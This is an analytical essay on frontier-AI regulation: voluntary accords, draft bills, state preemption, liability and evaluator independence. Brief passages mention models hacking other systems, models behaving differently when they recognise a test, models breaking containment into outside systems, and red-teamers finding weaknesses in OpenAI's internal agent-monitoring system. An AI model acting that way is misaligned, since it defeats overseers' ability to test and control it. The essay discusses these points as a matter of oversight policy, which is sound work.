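A company that expects a strict law can try to make the law look unnecessary. If it adopts some safeguards voluntarily, or backs a mild law, the people campaigning for a strict one may decide that the remaining improvement isn't worth the effort. Economists call this preemptive self-regulation. (Federal preemption of state laws is a separate idea, but companies can use it for the same purpose.)

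### Offering just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that political campaigns are expensive. People have to learn about a problem, organise and lobby before they get any law. Companies can act first by choosing how much restraint to offer before the public decides whether to campaign.

Suppose a strict law would give the public protection worth 60, and winning it would cost campaigners 25. The net gain would be 35, so they campaign for it. Now suppose the companies first voluntarily provide protection worth 36. The law would add only 24, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners don't pursue it. The public gets 36 instead of a net 35, and the companies avoid both the strict law and the expense of lobbying against it. Maxwell and colleagues worked out when self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once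 the costs of influencing policy are included.

The economists also tested the idea on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when membership grew. This is reasonable evidence that companies respond to such threats, though growing membership might also mean that customers cared more about the environment.

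The bargain gets much worse for the public if the numbers change. If the companies keep only half their promises, campaigners have given up 35 in return for 18. If the companies can raise the cost of a campaign from 25 to 50, for example by spending heavily against legislators who sponsor strict bills, they need to offer only a little more than 10. If campaigners expect a president to veto any bill they get passed, they may not start a campaign, and the companies needn't offer anything. The danger can also grow after the campaigners have disbanded.

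American factories have to report their toxic releases to a public register, so campaigners can check whether a company has cut them. Nothing comparable exists for safety work inside an AI laboratory.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

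Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator to check the same things independently.
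4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

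A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the Accord, which isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has with privacy policies, but terms as broad as "internal controls" would make a breach hard to prove.

The government can also punish a company informally. In June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company that embarrassed the president might have good reason to fear such punishment. But it depends on who is in favour at the White House, so whether a company is punished may have little to do with how careful it is.

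How much protection the Accord adds depends on what the companies would have done anyway. Thezvi notes that testing before release was already normal at the major laboratories. Outside auditors and board committees may be a change for some of the six companies. Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already accepted.

It is also unclear what threat the Accord was meant to address. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, noted that earlier economists saw such agreements as a cheap way to head off regulation. He suggested that a government may instead use them as a weak substitute when political opposition blocks stronger measures. Neither account quite fits a president who says he doesn't want strict regulation. The pressure came mostly from Congress and the states.

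If the companies hoped to satisfy Congress, they have not succeeded so far. Eight days after the signing, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for catastrophic risks (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). In December, AP still expected the party to struggle (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but they would normally need 60 senators to end debate on a bill and 67 to override a veto.

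State laws don't need the president's signature, and Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November. For the next two years, the states are probably the more credible threat of stricter law.

### The attempt to bar state laws

Federal preemption could remove the threat of stricter state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a large tax bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing state rules with federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

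Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, which angered White House officials (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* quotes Amodei calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". This counts in Anthropic's favour, because the moratorium would have freed the company from state rules without imposing any obligations in return. A company that wanted state laws to burden its rivals would also have opposed the moratorium, but the state laws expected at the time were too mild to burden anyone much.

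There are honest arguments for a single national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate that included Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, and argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but objected to freezing state law even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

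The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, but a state that expects years of litigation can decide to settle for less, much as campaigners do in Maxwell and colleagues' model.

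### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The table compares the two bills, using the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the summary of Anthropic's draft in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and the reactions thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

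| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Danger required | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Only have to register |
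| Detailed rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Almost no power to write them |
| State laws | No new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Overrides state rules on the same subjects, and possibly state orders to halt a model |

Some of the criticism applies to both bills. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects to the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties, and to letting only one department intervene. The FRONTIER Act would also bar everyone else in the federal government, including the president, from halting a model on these grounds, and it uses the same thresholds, which also appear in California's SB 53. The thresholds refer to the harm a model might do, so a break-in that caused little damage could still justify an order if it showed that the model could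 do much worse.

The more serious difference is who makes the decision. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who had listed Anthropic's competitive moves, read the draft as requiring officials to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would then have to consider how a halt would harm the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act first and defend the order afterwards. Anyone who defies the order faces fines of up to $10 million a day and, for a wilful violation, up to ten years in prison. The maximum daily fine is about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter, so prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

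Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to fear this, but that fear doesn't explain why the draft would leave evaluators unlicensed or take powers away from the states, which the president doesn't control. Calvin thought the draft would stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model's development or use. Such a clause could have had immediate consequences, because eight states are now asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

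In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, applied that condition to the October draft and judged the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. He said the draft put the June proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. The draft went further than earlier rules by letting a court halt a model's use inside the laboratory and by requiring developers to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Cimino promised to revise the preemption clause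 so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

The FRONTIER Act has its own weakness, which attracted less attention. It uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Officials can raise the threshold but not lower it, so as training gets more efficient, the law would probably miss a growing number of dangerous models every year. A legislator who cared only about safety would be unlikely to choose a threshold that can only be raised, so it would be worth finding out who asked for it.

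Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised outline of her bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Lawyers call this floor preemption. On 30 November, in the essay that set out his five principles, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling".

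Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts this sort of movement, since a company should offer more when a strict law becomes easier to win. But Anthropic could also have moved because it listened to its critics, and Cimino had promised changes before the election. A revised bill would be better evidence than the essay, because "primarily" and "in most areas" can be read in many ways. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but less detail in them.

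Anthropic's record in the states is somewhat better than its draft. It supported a Massachusetts AI safety bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Whether obeying the law should end a lawsuit

A mild safety law can also protect a company from lawsuits by people its products harm. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts usually treat obeying a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not proof. A statute can change this by making compliance a complete defence.

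Suppose the law requires a $10 million test, and another $20 million of safeguards would remove a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident. That risk has an expected cost of $50 million, so a company that has to compensate victims would save money on average by adding the safeguards. If passing the test protects it from lawsuits, a purely commercial company has no reason to spend the extra $20 million and will do only what the law requires.

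Critics said the 2025 moratorium would have gone even further. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper hosted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that the moratorium's wording was broad enough to block lawsuits by people whom AI had injured, defrauded or discriminated against. That may be an overstatement, because the House version exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. But companies could have spent years arguing in court about what the exemption covered, which is longer than most injured people can wait.

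Cimino defended preemption by pointing to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The Supreme Court has treated lawsuits differently in the two fields. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that a jury could punish a nuclear company under state law, even though nuclear safety regulation was a federal matter. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A federal AI law modelled on the medical device law could therefore end many lawsuits without mentioning immunity. Cimino says Anthropic's draft preserves state common law on liability, which should prevent this if the wording is clear.

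Amodei takes a firmer position in his November essay. He wants both liability and regulation, and he rejects the idea that compliance should protect companies from lawsuits. He also wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is the normal rule for negligence. Victims would still have to prove carelessness, though, and the company holds most of the evidence. Transparency laws can help them, because once a developer has published its safety framework, a victim's lawyer can ask why the company didn't follow it.

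The FRONTIER Act contains a compliance defence for outside evaluators, but not for developers. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and an evaluator that had followed the act and official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But protection this broad removes much of an evaluator's financial reason to be careful.

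In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) warn against repeating Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. They credit the law with making the modern internet possible but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children. Courts are still working out ways around it thirty years later.

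### Accusing others of capture to stop a rule

Companies that oppose regulation can also use the idea of capture, which some supporters of AI rules call reverse regulatory capture. An industry that wants no rules tells the public that any proposed rule is a plot by its largest members, and people who distrust big companies then help defeat a law that would have restrained those companies. This can happen, but accusations of reverse capture can be as lazy as accusations of regulatory capture. LeCun's worry about open-weight models, for example, was reasonable even though Meta stood to gain from it.

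One way to tell whether capture is a critic's real objection to a safety law is to ask what they want instead. If the law favours incumbents, legislators can exempt small firms, pay for their tests or limit the duties on open models. A critic who rejects all of these and still wants no law probably has another objection. It may be a principled one, such as a fear of government control over what people can build, but the critic should then argue it on those grounds.

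The opponents' financial interests deserve the same attention as Anthropic's. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had kept stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Meta put $65 million into its political campaign on AI for the 2026 midterms, then unusually took back $25 million, according to a report quoted by thezvi. Andreessen and Horowitz, two of the main donors to Leading the Future, invest in AI companies that regulation could slow.

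Evidence from their side also needs checking. CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws delay adoption, which nobody has measured well. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

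Safety work can help a company avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge describe two ways. Companies can use techniques such as encryption or synthetic data to argue that their use of people's information falls outside existing privacy law. They can also present their own evaluations and alignment methods as the natural way to govern AI, which draws regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The Accord fits the second pattern fairly well, since the companies that promised to meet standards will also help write them.

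Yew and Judge explain how a safeguard can be politically useful, but such a safeguard can still work. Encryption protects data, and an evaluation can find a dangerous flaw whatever the company's reason for running it. To show capture, a critic would need to find a case where officials dropped or weakened a rule because of such a safeguard, as the company had intended.

### Pressure on the EU's AI Act

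The EU is a better test of capture by opponents because it has already passed a law that companies can try to weaken. In June 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, the category that carries heavier duties under the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the models he wanted to license, but OpenAI made the stricter request in the country where binding law was further off.

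In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. The European Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay that November. The resulting amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices by 12 months, to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

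This case comes closer to passing Carpenter and Moss's test than most accusations against American developers. The original Act provides a baseline for the public interest, the amendment moved away from it, and companies openly asked for the change. But the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and a legislator with no ties to industry might also have delayed duties that companies didn't yet know how to fulfil. Companies supply many of the experts who write those standards, so it would matter whether any of them had deliberately slowed the work.

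The delay also did little for frontier developers as such. It mainly helped companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring and credit decisions. The Act's duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

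## Who checks the companies and who pays them

Almost every proposal for regulating frontier AI relies on outsiders to test the models or check that companies have kept their promises. Even the voluntary White House Accord calls for its six signatories to hire an outside auditor. If the auditor needs the company's goodwill, the company can weaken a strict rule without lobbying anyone.

### Four arrangements

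The table compares the main arrangements as people have proposed or tried them for AI. A law could change most of the details.

| | Who appoints and can dismiss the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator can see and publish | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government agency** | The executive branch | Taxpayers | Sees what the law lets it demand; secrecy rules limit publication | The agency, if the law says so |
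| **Licensed private evaluators** | Usually the company, though the government can withdraw a licence | Usually the company | Whatever the law or licence requires | The government, using the evaluator's findings |
| **Industry body under government supervision** | The body's board | The leading developers | Models that developers submit before release; publication rules are unsettled | Nobody at first, later the body |
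| **Embedded evaluators, as of 2026** | The company | The company or the evaluator's own donors | In principle, about what an employee sees; the company can redact reports | Nobody outside the company |

A government agency doesn't need the companies' money, and no company can dismiss it, but it depends on whoever is in power. In 2026 the administration hired a new director for CAISI, the federal testing centre, and fired him within days, according to *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by a former White House staffer. The remaining staff reportedly spent much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model under an order to stop work. Politics can also prevent a review from starting. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, David Sacks got President Trump to scrap an executive order in May that would have put models through an extended government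 review. Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) argues for independent standard-setters and auditors instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

Amodei calls the private testing option in his June plan "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in 2019. Evaluators compete to offer better and cheaper tests. The government sets the safety outcomes and removes evaluators that fail to achieve them, but evaluators could still compete by being lenient.

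Bond ratings worked similarly before the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators recognised a few rating agencies, and the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment by the banks wasn't the only cause, since the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. But the episode shows why the FRONTIER Act's licences for evaluators would be stronger than the registration in Anthropic's October draft, because a regulator can threaten to take a licence away.

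### The "DMV for AI"

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, who pay for it. According to the Cato Institute (2026), FINRA and its predecessors relied on the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, reviewed the rules and kept authority over major decisions. Thomas (2026), who proposed a version for AI in April 2026, says Google adopted the structure in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan.

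TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposed standards body that the leading laboratories would fund. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. According to Fortune (2026), the body would also write the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier". An organisation funded by the leading companies would therefore decide which of their competitors it regulates, and that power deserves more scrutiny than it has received.

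The Trump administration was considering something similar. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC. Companies had complained that the government was intervening case by case, without clear standards.

Sacks attacked the idea in August. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait for tests while China moved ahead, and said the word "self" in "self-regulatory organization" was a "total fig leaf" for a new government regulator. He said the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

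Sacks is right that the plan is less voluntary than it first appears, because Hassabis wants the tests to become compulsory. Sacks is less accurate in presenting Amodei as a force behind it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the first day. Sacks's complaints also imply different risks. The main risk is political interference if the body merely carries out the government's wishes, but it is capture if the companies run the body, in which case the remedy might be more government control.

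The queue for testing is a serious objection. If the body can test ten models a month and developers submit twelve, 24 models will be waiting after a year, and a new one will have to wait more than two months. That would hurt a challenger with one unreleased model more than an incumbent with several already on sale. OpenAI's June proposal avoids the queue by letting a developer release its model if the tester misses the deadline, but this gives companies a reason to keep the tester short of staff. Fees that rise with the number of submissions would be better, since the body could hire more testers as demand grew.

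Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Large chains find the rules easier to follow, but the public is better off with food inspections than without them. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it applies less well to AI, where only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model.

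The small number of developers also makes FINRA an awkward model. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can upset one without endangering its budget. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply about 17% of its income. Making the fees compulsory would remove much of the leverage this gives them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the proposals leave several questions open, including how the body would be funded and whether it would have guaranteed access to models or only the access each laboratory chose to give it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea but notes the older objection that such bodies are opaque and exercise powers that belong to government.

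Bessent later warned the House Financial Services Committee against regulatory capture by the large laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. An industry-funded body is consistent with that warning only if the companies can't use their money to control it.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, which they describe in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). They randomly assigned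 about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years, and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. Plants received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors whose measurements matched the back-checks earned more.

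Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney emissions. Independent measurements put the real figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently knew how to take accurate readings but had lacked a reason to report them.

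The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Because the researchers introduced the main changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool or the back-checks.

Much of this should carry over to AI when an evaluator is checking a fact. Anthropic's computer logs should show, for example, whether it has kept to its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. A second evaluator could check a sample of the same logs and catch the first if they had ignored a breach.

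It is harder to check whether a model is dangerous than to check a factory's emissions. Two auditors measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but honest evaluators can disagree about how likely a model is to deceive its users. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If a back-check by a second evaluator gave a different result, it would not show which evaluator was wrong.

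Randomly assigning auditors would also help less with AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, while there are few frontier developers and perhaps a handful of organisations able to evaluate them, so a developer could try to stay on good terms with every evaluator. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which is probably why more honest reports led to less pollution. A truthful report about an AI model may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it.

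### The Accenture contract

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, works under terms much like Gujarat's old ones. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for pacing, that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

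In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company "expects to invest" at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over that period, but the figure is a forecast of each company's spending, not the price of the contract. The size of Accenture's fee is not public.

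Accenture's sales of Claude-based products may be a bigger conflict of interest than the fee, because if its subsidiary Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, it would be damaging a product that Accenture sells. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to sell AI systems built on Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture launched a security product powered by Claude in March 2026, and expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year.

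On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. They wrote that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. Accenture fails the condition about other business.

Anthropic has a partial defence. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so losing the evaluation work would hurt it less than it would a small firm. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name further evaluators. Anthropic also said that funding should eventually come from a pool or from government, and that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent.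 Accepting a conflicted evaluator for a few months is reasonable if the alternative is having none, but much less so if the arrangement is still in place in two years.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

Critics have been more suspicious of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has evaluated models from most of the leading developers. Amodei named it in September as an example of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about METR paying for part of the work itself.

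METR says it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It also earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. The companies do give it "significant free tokens" (free use of their models), which it needs for its research.

The American Conservative alleges that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's list of supporters doesn't include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, its current name, but the list isn't complete. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave a grant to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an internal team. The magazine is right about the marriage, but Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in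 2025.

The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which relies on the *New York Post*, notes that Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, was once Dario Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. METR's own records confirm that it separated from the Center in 2023. A stronger connection, which The Blaze misses, is that Anthropic named Christiano in September 2023 as one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. He left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government. The Blaze's other evidence, such as the number of METR staff who came from Oxford, is much weaker.

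METR's own list of donors is the best support for the charge. It includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in the same round, and his foundation Schmidt Sciences also supports METR. So do individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. So METR can truthfully say it takes no money from AI companies, even though some of its donors have a financial interest in one. The critics give no example of a donor influencing a review.

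METR's recent work is a better test of its independence than its social ties are. In October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR questioned the company's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the report and found that it understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who previously worked at Open Philanthropy, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on the progress it expected.

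An evaluator protecting Anthropic would probably not have published these findings two weeks before the company went public. But both results also suited Anthropic in some ways, since the low risk could reassure investors and the rapid acceleration supports Amodei's case for pacing. People at METR and Anthropic broadly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a shared bias might lead METR to exaggerate future dangers as easily as to excuse present ones. Evaluators with a different outlook would be a useful check on that bias.

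### What evaluators have seen so far

METR's most detailed look inside a frontier company was its assessment of Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR called its access "unprecedented", Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR interviewed employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

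Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. METR could still freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR conceded that this forces the public to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

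Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the company decided for itself how to apply them. McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept that promise.

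OpenAI also let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. These visits produced useful results, but a researcher who comes for three weeks with an agreed task can't follow a model through its training or notice problems outside that task.

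Embedded evaluators still lack the full employee-like access that the laboratories promised. In December, thezvi attributed this partly to trade secrets. Anthropic had acknowledged in September that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until someone writes those standards, each company will decide what "employee-like access" means. Even an employee of a frontier laboratory may know little about secret projects in other teams.

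METR's need for access gives Anthropic more power over it than old friendships do. Anthropic can't cut METR's salaries, but it can decline to invite METR back. It hasn't done so yet, despite several critical reviews. Anthropic also had good reasons to look open while it was preparing for a stock market listing, and those reasons may weaken now that it has sold its shares.

### Lessons from bank supervision

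Amodei cites banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators, because some government supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors have more independence and power than embedded AI evaluators. A bank can't choose its supervisors or send them away, it doesn't pay their salaries, and the law requires it to show them its books. Supervisors can also order a bank to change its behaviour, though they usually keep their findings secret.

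Even with those protections, supervisors can come to see things as the banks they oversee do. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff were too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up. One employee told him that capture had set in within the first three weeks on the job. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings and said the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

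Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi measured leniency more systematically in "Inconsistent Regulators" (2014). Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a schedule the banks don't control. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy and had fewer resources in some cases, but the study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This suggests that who employs an evaluator can affect the ratings, and that alternating between two evaluators can expose leniency that neither would reveal alone.

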